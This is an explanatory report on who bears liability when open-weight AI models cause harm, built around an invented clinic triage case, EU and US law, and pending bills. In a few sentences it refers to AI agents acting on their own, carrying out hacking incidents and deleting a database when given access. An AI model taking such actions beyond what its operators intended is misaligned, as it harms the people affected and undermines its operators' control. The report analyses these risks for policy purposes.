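# How liability for deployers affects the release and use of open-weight AI models

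## Open-weight models, the firms that deploy them and the basics of liability

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3, is an AI model with weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed partner, and customers pay to send it requests.

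Liability law determines who pays when someone is harmed. For an AI system built on an open-weight model, the main candidates are the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, and the developer, which trained the model and released it. Courts and legislatures can make either or both pay, or leave the loss with the injured person. Deployers that expect to pay for accidents may take more care, choose a different model or drop the project, and developers that expect to pay may stop publishing weights.

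### Who releases open-weight models and who uses them

Chinese companies release most of the capable open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four leading families: GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. American companies release some too, though not always their best. According to the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues), OpenAI has published open-weight models while keeping its flagships closed, and in April 2026 Meta introduced a model called Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Companies revisit the business decision of whether to release weights. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Meta was releasing open models again by August.

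Developers build on Qwen more than on any other model family, though counts of its use differ. Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, or modified versions made by others. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 2.045 billion downloads for the year to August 2026 and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face figures that put Google second, with 82,506 derivatives, and show developers adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Most Qwen derivatives are light modifications. In a slightly earlier count, the dataset *hf derivatives monthly* lists 134,553, of which 94,320 are adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and only 28,908 are full fine-tunes.

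The counts are a poor measure of how many firms deploy open-weight models. They leave out private deployments, so a hospital's in-house version of Qwen would not appear in them. They also include many models that hardly anyone uses. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Downloads could be this concentrated among models whether there were a handful of deployers or a hundred thousand.

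Better evidence on business use comes from the companies that route requests to models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that at one of them, Vercel, the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers may not resemble clinics or banks, but the trend toward open-weight models is clear enough. Price is one attraction, and Hedlin adds that firms like being able to modify a model and keep their data on systems they control.

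Firms that deploy open-weight models also give up less capability than they once did. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model is at least half a year behind in hacking and related skills.

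A lag of a few months hardly matters for much ordinary office work. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and leading closed models score almost the same on DevRev's tests of such work. Where this is true, a deployer worried about liability for an open-weight model can switch to a closed one with little loss in performance, though it will pay more and have less control.

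### From the developer to the patient

Several organisations can handle a model before it affects a patient, as in this invented case. A developer trains a general-purpose language model and posts the weights online. A health-software firm downloads them and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on several years of medical triage notes. The firm pays a host, a company that sells access to open-weight models on its own servers, to run the fine-tuned model. A clinic subscribes to the software and uses it to sort patients' messages into emergency, same-day and routine. A man writes that his jaw aches and he feels unusually tired. The software marks his message as routine, and nobody rings him until the next day. By then he has had a heart attack that leaves lasting damage.

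Any of the four organisations may have contributed. The developer's model may have been weak on unusual symptoms from the start. The software firm's notes may have come mostly from younger patients. The host may have compressed the model to save memory, making it somewhat less accurate, and the clinic may have stopped asking a nurse to read the messages marked routine. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that two systems with identical weights can behave very differently, because so much depends on the software around them. One bad outcome at one clinic is therefore weak evidence about the weights.

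| Party | Controls | Knows | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety tests, the decision to release | Its own test results; little about later uses | Nothing from the download itself; sometimes hosting fees or customers for other products |
| Health-software firm | Fine-tuning, the model's standing instructions, the interface | Its medical data and its own tests; seldom the original training data | Subscriptions |
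| Host | Servers, compression, which version runs | Volume of requests, sometimes their content | A fee for use |
| Clinic | Which messages go to the assistant, whether staff check the results | Its patients and what happens to them | Saved staff time |
| Patient | What he writes | His symptoms; perhaps not that software sorted his message | A quicker reply, when it works |

The software firm and the clinic are both deployers, since the firm builds the model into a product and the clinic uses it in its work. A rule that makes "the deployer" liable therefore has to specify which of them is liable. The patient has dealt only with the clinic. A third party in the strict sense is someone who has no contract with the developer or a deployer and had no chance to bargain with either, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot.

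The last column of the table needs some explanation, because it is not obvious why a developer would give away an expensive model. Alibaba publishes Qwen weights for free but charges deployers who want it to host and run the models, as Xu and colleagues note. Meta released its Llama models to make them an industry standard and to undercut rivals that charge for access, according to Nobel and colleagues. Hosting is also a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, about twice the volume that OpenAI's paid interface for developers handled at the end of March. In the clinic's case, the host earns money on every message, while the developer may earn nothing.

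### How the chain differs from that of a closed model

With a closed model, the clinic or its software supplier has a contract with whoever sells access, and a large customer can try to negotiate warranties. Someone who downloads weights usually accepts a standard licence. Nobel and colleagues write that open-source licences almost universally disclaim warranties and liability and offer the material "as is". Some open-weight licences also restrict what the deployer may do. Meta's Llama licence, for example, lists prohibited uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission.

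The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how others use it. Each request to a model can leave a record, and whoever runs the model holds the records that would reveal a pattern of mistakes. If the triage assistant regularly misjudged heart attacks in women, the clinic, the software firm or the host might discover it, but the developer would have to wait for someone to report it.

The developer also cannot fix copies already in circulation, whereas the provider of a closed model can change it for every customer at once, or switch it off. As Hedlin says, a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. This does have one advantage for a careful deployer, because the model that the clinic tested in March is still the model it runs in October,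 provided the host does not change it.

These differences shrink when the developer also hosts the model. A firm that uses Qwen through Alibaba's cloud has a contract with the developer, and the developer controls the running copy. The legal position of an open-weight model can therefore depend on where the copy runs.

Openness comes in degrees, too. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, including training data, source code, weights, standing instructions and usage records, and argue that each can be more or less open. In their survey of ten prominent models, six had public weights, but no developer published its usage records and only Nvidia had opened even part of its training data. Mozilla more recently checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source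 AI. The missing information limits how much care a deployer can take. The software firm can test the model on a thousand sample messages, but it cannot look up whether the developer trained it on reliable cardiology texts or on internet forums.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the clinic took less care than a reasonable clinic would, perhaps by dropping the nurse's check, and that this lapse caused his injury. Under strict liability, the clinic would have to pay for harm its activity caused, however careful it had been.

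Product liability rules make producers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. Jurisdictions differ on whether software or model weights count as products. Where they do, the patient could bring a claim against the firms that made the assistant, not only against the clinic.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's legal losses. If the software firm has indemnified the clinic, the clinic still owes the patient but can recover the money from the software firm. This protects the clinic only to the extent that the software firm can pay. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages it may owe, and a start-up with a few months' cash can easily be judgment-proof.

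### How economists think about accidents

In the standard economic analysis of accident law, *x* is what a party spends on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. The expected harm is *p(x)L*, and the efficient level of care minimizes *x* + *p(x)L*. A party that must pay all of *L* after every accident it causes has this sum as its own expected cost, so it has reason to choose the efficient level of care even if no regulator specifies it.

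Suppose that the clinic's assistant, unchecked, causes a serious injury once in 10,000 messages, and that each injury costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 a message. Suppose also that a nurse's check costs $30 a message and cuts the risk to one in 50,000, or $20 of expected harm. The total cost of checking and expected harm then falls from $100 to $50. If adding a doctor's check costs another $60 and reduces expected harm by only $10 more, the efficient choice is to have a nurse check the messages but not a doctor.

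Negligence and strict liability can both bring this about. If courts treat the nurse's check as reasonable care, a clinic that would otherwise owe $100 a message in expected damages will pay $30 to avoid them. The two rules differ in their effect on the amount of activity, here the number of messages the clinic gives to the assistant. Under negligence, the careful clinic pays only for the nurse and patients bear the remaining $20, so the clinic will use the assistant for any message where the benefit exceeds $30. Under strict liability, the clinic bears the full $50 and uses the assistant only where the benefit exceeds that. A use worth $40 therefore goes ahead under negligence but stops under strict liability, and stopping it is efficient because its full cost is $50.

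The argument weakens if the clinic cannot pay the full damages. If it has only $200,000 in assets and insurance, its expected cost without the nurse drops from $100 a message to $20. Using the nurse would reduce that by only $16 and cost $30, so the clinic does without her. Stricter liability does not help much when damages already exceed what the clinic can pay.

It also weakens when more than one party can prevent the accident. If the clinic alone pays, the developer has no direct legal reason to run a safety test that would cost it $1 and save clinics $5. It may run the test anyway to attract users who prefer safer models, but this works only if deployers can tell which models are safer. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the probabilities, which probably isn't true for a newly fine-tuned model.

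### What deployer liability could change

Liability for deployers could reduce the use of open-weight models, as clinics go back to sorting messages by hand. It could also concentrate use in large firms, which can afford testing, lawyers and insurance that a small practice cannot. Or it could shift use to other models, most obviously closed ones whose sellers offer contractual guarantees. These effects can occur together, and total use could rise even as the number of small deployers falls. Deployers would probably not switch models immediately, because they build up knowledge of a particular model's strengths and failures and lose some of it by switching, as Xu and colleagues stress.

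A liability rule aimed at deployers does not make the developer pay damages, but it could still affect the decision to release open weights by reducing the number of users and the hosting income they bring. A rule aimed at developers affects that decision directly. A developer that gives weights away cannot raise its price to cover expected damages, as a company that sells access can, and each new user adds to what it may owe. There is little direct evidence of these effects for open-weight models, so most of the available measurements come from other industries, such as medical devices, vaccines and aircraft. In those industries, a manufacturer that leaves the market stops supplying the product, whereas weights that people have already downloaded keep working after the developer leaves.

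## Who is liable today in the European Union and the United States

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a liability rule written specifically for open-weight models, so the man whose heart attack the triage assistant missed would have to rely on general rules. In both places, his most direct claims would be against the clinic, for careless medical practice, and the health-software firm, for selling a defective product. The model's developer would be harder to hold liable. EU law exempts developers that release open-source software outside any commercial activity. American law has no such exemption, but it is unclear whether posted weights count as a product, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that an American court may struggle to reach. Several proposals in Congress would change this, but none has passed.

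### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) replaces a directive from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. If the triage assistant went on sale in 2025, the old rules still govern a claim about it. Patients in a country that misses the deadline would be worse off, because an EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Their courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the new directive as far as that law's wording allows.

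The 1985 directive covers movable goods and electricity, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that includes software. In the 2021 *Krone* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A seller of triage software could try to cite that ruling in its defence.

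The new directive removes most of this doubt. It treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its recitals (explanatory notes at the front) list AI systems as an example. Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove only a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

The health-software firm is therefore liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, including for defects in the open-weight model inside it, which the firm did not train and cannot fully inspect. The recitals address a nearly identical case, in which a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product. The manufacturer is liable for defects in that software, and the software's original author is not.

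The developer may not be liable at all, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that posts weights on Hugging Face is the clearest example. Alibaba is a harder case, because a free supply can still be commercial and Qwen brings in hosting income. The recitals treat a supply as commercial when the supplier receives a price for the software, or receives personal data that it uses for more than security and compatibility. They do not address a company that gives away one product to sell another. A court could rule either way, though a release that supports a large company's cloud business does not look much like the volunteer work that the exemption was meant to protect.

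The licence also matters, because the recitals describe open-source software as software with openly shared source code that anyone can run, change and redistribute. Meta's Llama licence probably fails this test because it restricts use. A model under a permissive licence is more likely to qualify, but it is unsettled whether sharing the weights is enough when the developer keeps its training code and data private. Developers could also argue that weights are only numbers until a program runs them, and so are information, which the recitals say is not a product. That argument seems weak for a model that comes with the code needed to run it.

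If the exemption does not apply, the developer is the manufacturer of a component. The patient could then claim the full amount from either the developer or the software firm, provided the model itself was defective. The developer could still avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design, for example from the software firm's standing instructions to treat tiredness as harmless. The directive also makes the importer liable for products from outside the EU, but the importer of downloadable weights may be the software firm itself.

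### Fine-tuning, hosting and in-house systems

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for medical triage could easily qualify. This changes little in the clinic case, because the software firm is already the assistant's manufacturer. It matters more for a company that sells only fine-tuned weights.

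Such a company is not liable for a defect in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence works better for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag than for a neural network, where fine-tuning can change every weight. Even a small adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, can change how the whole model behaves. The company would probably have to run the original model on the patient's message and show that it made the same mistake.

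The host's liability depends on what it did. Because it sells a service, it cannot use the exemption for non-commercial software, and a digital service that a product needs to work can count as a component of that product. If the host compressed the model and this made it miss heart attacks, the patient has a reasonable claim against the host. The same reasoning applies to Alibaba when it runs Qwen on its own cloud, whether or not the free download is exempt.

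The clinic is the least exposed to liability under the directive if it buys the assistant from someone else, because it is then only a user. In the *Dutrueux* case of 2011, a defective heated mattress burned a boy during surgery at a French hospital. The Court of Justice decided that the 1985 directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that only uses a defective product, and that France could keep its rule that public hospitals are liable without fault. The clinic's liability therefore varies by country. In most countries, the patient would have to show that the clinic fell below the standard of a competent clinic, perhaps by dropping the nurse's check.

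A clinic that builds its own assistant from Qwen loses this protection. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so the clinic would be strictly liable for the assistant's defects. If the developer is exempt, the clinic might also be the only party the patient could sue under the directive. If the clinic had built the assistant on a closed model, the company selling access would share the liability as a commercial component supplier. EU law therefore gives small deployers a reason to buy finished products, and to prefer closed models if they build their own.

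The new directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or records of requests. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A software firm that knows little about how its open-weight model was trained may struggle to rebut this presumption.

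### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and breaches can lead to fines, but it does not give injured people a right to compensation. Its rules still affect liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective when it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the injury in question. National courts can also treat a breach as evidence of negligence.

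The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. An assistant that picks out emergencies from a clinic's messages would probably qualify. The clinic would then have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent staff to oversee it, and keep its automatic records for at least six months. If the clinic had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and tell the supplier. A clinic that had dropped its nurse's check without adding other human oversight would have difficulty showing that it had complied.

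These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until the relevant date, a patient suing a clinic cannot point to a breach of the Act's high-risk rules.

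The Act places heavier duties on a provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A clinic that downloads Qwen and uses it to sort patients does the last of these. It would have to carry out the same risk management, documentation and testing as a medical-software company, which few small practices could do.

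The Act's exemptions for open-source AI help developers more than deployers. Open-source systems are outside most of the Act unless someone puts them to a high-risk use. Developers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on their models, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. This exemption does not cover the largest models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, or, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, models with restrictive licences, such as those that cap the number of users. An exempt developer may therefore skip the documentation that the software firm would want when it assesses the model for medical use.

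Under the same guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the software firm can be fully responsible for its triage system without becoming responsible for the underlying model.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people suing for negligence over AI, including those suing deployers. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so negligence claims against clinics are still governed by the national laws of the 27 member states.

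Some members of the European Parliament want to reopen the question. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from such agents.

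### Negligence and product liability in the United States

Most American liability law comes from the states and their courts. The patient's simplest claim would be against the clinic for medical negligence, and he would usually need an expert to testify about what a competent clinic does. If most clinics still have a nurse read the messages marked routine, dropping the check looks careless, but the clinic has a good defence if most have stopped. Whether the model was open-weight or closed doesn't affect this claim, except that choosing a poorly tested model could itself be careless.

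In the United States, the clinic would seldom face strict product liability, because courts generally treat hospitals and doctors as providers of a service, not sellers of the devices they use. The health-software firm does sell its software, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A program that labels messages as emergency or routine seems more like a chart than a mushroom guide.

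*Garcia v. Character Technologies* offers some guidance on AI. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued Google and the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas in the chatbot's messages. The judge also let the claim against Google continue, on the theory that it had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in integrating it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on either point.

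Google's alleged role differs from that of a typical open-weight developer. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the final product defective. Someone who only posts weights online does not participate in integration. The patient would therefore have to show that the model was defective as released, and a general-purpose model may not be defective just because it is mediocre at cardiology.

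Giving the weights away does not necessarily protect the developer from liability. The *Restatement* covers companies that distribute products without selling them, including those that do so to promote another business. A company that releases weights to win hosting customers fits that description better than a university or a hobbyist does. A negligence claim does not require a sale either. A developer that knew its model gave dangerous medical answers and released it without a warning could be liable, although it would argue that the software firm's fine-tuning and the clinic's choices were the real causes of the harm. American courts do not seem to have decided a case about a free release of weights.

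The "as is" terms in an open-source licence do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them. But if the software firm pays the patient and then tries to recover the money from the developer, the developer can invoke the disclaimer that the firm accepted when it downloaded the model.

Suing a foreign developer is also difficult in practice. An American court needs jurisdiction over the developer, and offering weights for download worldwide may not connect it closely enough to the patient's state. Even if the patient won, he would probably have trouble collecting the money in China. His lawyer would likely concentrate on the clinic and the software firm, which are nearby and may be insured.

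### State laws on deployers and open source

Colorado passed the best-known state law on AI deployers in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what a Colorado clinic must do now. The law would not have compensated this patient anyway, because it dealt with discrimination and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Texas's AI law has a similar limit on enforcement. Since January 2026, it has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

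Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the patient's lawsuit, the clinic, the software firm and the developer could still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. The statute makes no exception for open-weight models.

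*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how California lawmakers revised a law in 2026 that requires operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps. The revision exempts those who distribute an operating system or application under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own age legislation. These provisions do not exempt open-weight developers from liability, though lawmakers could use the same wording to do so.

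### Bills and drafts in Congress

The Trump administration has so far preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts interviewed by Bloomberg were less confident, because it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame when an AI agent causes harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

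The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, covers deployers in more detail than any other proposal. It would create a federal right to sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and make them strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the text to a model product liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislatures.

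A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it and so caused harm. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was present, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer could not be brought before the court or could not pay, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer could then seek to recover the money from the developer, but would have little chance of getting it from a company that is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction.

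This last rule would matter a great deal for open-weight models. Suppose a clinic runs an unmodified model, and a defect in it causes a $1 million injury. If a solvent American company developed the model, the clinic leaves the case and pays nothing. If the developer is a Chinese company beyond the court's reach, the clinic can owe the full $1 million. The AI LEAD Act is meant to reduce this problem by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. A developer that fails to do so may not deploy its products there, but a ban would not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

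The bill's definition of substantial modification could make open-weight licences more restrictive over time. A change counts only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and if it also alters the system's purpose, function or design. Open-weight licences usually authorise modification, so a software firm that fine-tunes Qwen for triage could argue that its work was not a substantial modification. If that argument succeeded, Qwen's developer would lose a defence based on the modification. The firm might still be liable as the developer of the triage assistant, since it designed and coded that product. But for Qwen's developer, a broad licence would be riskier than one that prohibited medical use.

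The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for open-source developers. The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability under it, which would put the usual "as is" disclaimer in doubt. It would also apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harmful conduct came earlier, so a developer could be liable for weights that it published years ago and cannot withdraw.

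Senator Cynthia Lummis took nearly the opposite approach in the *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that would protect developers when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the training data, tests and limitations, publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, and give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and would lose its protection if a late update caused the harm. The bill would not protect developers who engage in reckless or wilful misconduct. Professionals would still have to check the product's output and take responsibility for their advice, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*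 (2025), published by the senator's office.

The clinic seems to be the kind of user Lummis had in mind, but the developer's immunity might not apply to the patient's case. The bill defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using the tool. If no doctor or nurse read the message that the assistant marked as routine, nobody exercised judgment about it. The clinic may therefore have removed the developer's immunity, as well as a safeguard for the patient, when it dropped the nurse's check.

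The RISE Act does not mention open weights. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or modifies an AI product or sells one under its own name, so the software firm could seek the same immunity as the company that trained the model. Each would presumably have to document its own part. This would be awkward for developers that keep their training data private, and for the software firm, which could not describe data it had never seen. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a tracking page, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction in June 2025.

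Newer proposals focus on the most advanced models and on AI agents, which act with little supervision. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft fits the case of the pedestrian struck by a delivery robot better than that of the patient, who has a relationship with the clinic and whose injury came from a wrong label rather than an agent acting on its own.

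The SAFE AI Act has a similar provision. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jacobs emphasised in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that states could adopt stronger protections. None of the three sponsors mentions open-weight models in the announcement.

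For open weights, the effect of both drafts would depend heavily on who counts as the developer of a modified copy. If the developer is always the company that trained the original model, that company could be liable for thousands of versions it has never tested. If each firm that fine-tunes the model becomes its developer, a start-up could take on liability that Congress had designed for the largest AI companies. The AI LEAD Act at least has a test for this, though it works oddly with permissive licences.

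Other proposals would hold both developers and deployers responsible. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require both groups to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a narrower duty for developers of the most advanced models to address catastrophic risks. Their version would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

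The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, possibly with different definitions. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Liable party | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer of the assistant; commercial component suppliers; firms that substantially modify a product | Exempts non-commercial open-source developers; a firm that builds the model into its product is liable for the model's defects |
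| EU AI Act (high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers and deployers face fines; no compensation for patients | Lighter duties for many open-source developers; no exemption for high-risk uses |
| National negligence law in EU countries | Usually the clinic, if careless; some countries have strict liability for hospitals | No general exemption |
| US negligence law | Any party whose carelessness caused the injury, most readily the clinic | No general exemption; developer's duty unsettled |
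| US product liability law | Software firm, if software is a product; developer, if the model was defective as released | A free release can still count as commercial distribution |
| California's AB 316 (in force) | Creates no new liability; removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Covers those who develop, modify or use AI, with no open-source exception |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developer; deployer if it modifies or misuses the system, or if the developer cannot answer | No exemption; permissive licences may weaken the developer's defence |
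| RISE Act (bill) | Professional user, if the developer meets the conditions for immunity | No separate rule; developers would have to disclose training data sources |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developer, even if careful | Depends on who counts as the developer of a modified model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developer, for unintended actions against third parties | Depends on who counts as the developer of a modified model |

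## The case for placing liability on deployers

The usual argument for making deployers liable is that they control what a model does in practice. The health-software firm and the clinic, not Alibaba, decided that Qwen would sort patients' messages and that nobody would read the ones marked routine. Economists also argue that a deployer that pays for accidents has reason to check an AI system's output when a check is worth its cost, and to avoid a system that is too unreliable.

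### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, applies the control argument to open-weight models in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He points out that people choose a model's data, its tools and whether it may act without approval, mostly after the developer has released it. For example, a model inside a coding agent can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if whoever set up the agent gave it the necessary access.

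In the clinic's case, the missing safeguard was a nurse, which a developer could not have provided. The argument for deployer liability is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the provider of a closed model keeps some control after a customer starts using it. Buytaert compares open weights to Drupal's code. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not responsible just because it wrote the software. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 1998, when it protected most suppliers of implant materials from lawsuits over finished implants.

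Buytaert does not want deployers to bear all the responsibility, however. He would hold developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. His model is road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later injures someone. The bar example weakens the case for exempting developers completely, because the bar is liable for its decision to serve even though it has no control over the driving, and a developer similarly controls the decision to release. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because cars must meet safety standards and their makers can recall them, while a clinic that downloads a model may have neither protection.

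Slater argues that a party's obligations should reflect what it knows as well as what it controls. Different parties may have the knowledge and the control. The clinic controls how it uses the assistant, but it knows little about how Alibaba trained Qwen.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies made a broader case for open weights in a letter of 24 July 2026. Google and OpenAI soon joined them, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) appeared three days after the letter. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention liability or who should compensate injured people. Its signatories oppose "premature restrictions" on open models and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Liability would fit that description because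 nobody pays until someone has been hurt, but this is true whether developers or deployers are liable.

The signatories also concede that weights are beyond the developer's control after release. This is a good reason not to hold the developer liable for a clinic's later choices, but also a reason to examine the release more closely, since that is the developer's last chance to prevent harm. The companies include developers, such as Meta and Mistral, and firms that mostly use AI, such as DoorDash and Spotify, so they might not have agreed on a statement about who should pay.

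The European Parliament endorsed the control argument in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the European Commission for new legislation. The resolution held that an AI system's operator should be liable because the operator controls a risk, as a car's owner does. It added that the operator is often the first party an injured person can identify. Parliament passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, but the Commission never proposed the law it described.

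The resolution covered two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as the clinic, benefits from the system and has some control over its risk. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. An injured person could have claimed the full amount from any operator, and the operators would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had. A developer that only posted weights would probably not have counted as a backend operator, because it provides no continuing service, but one that also hosted the model might have.

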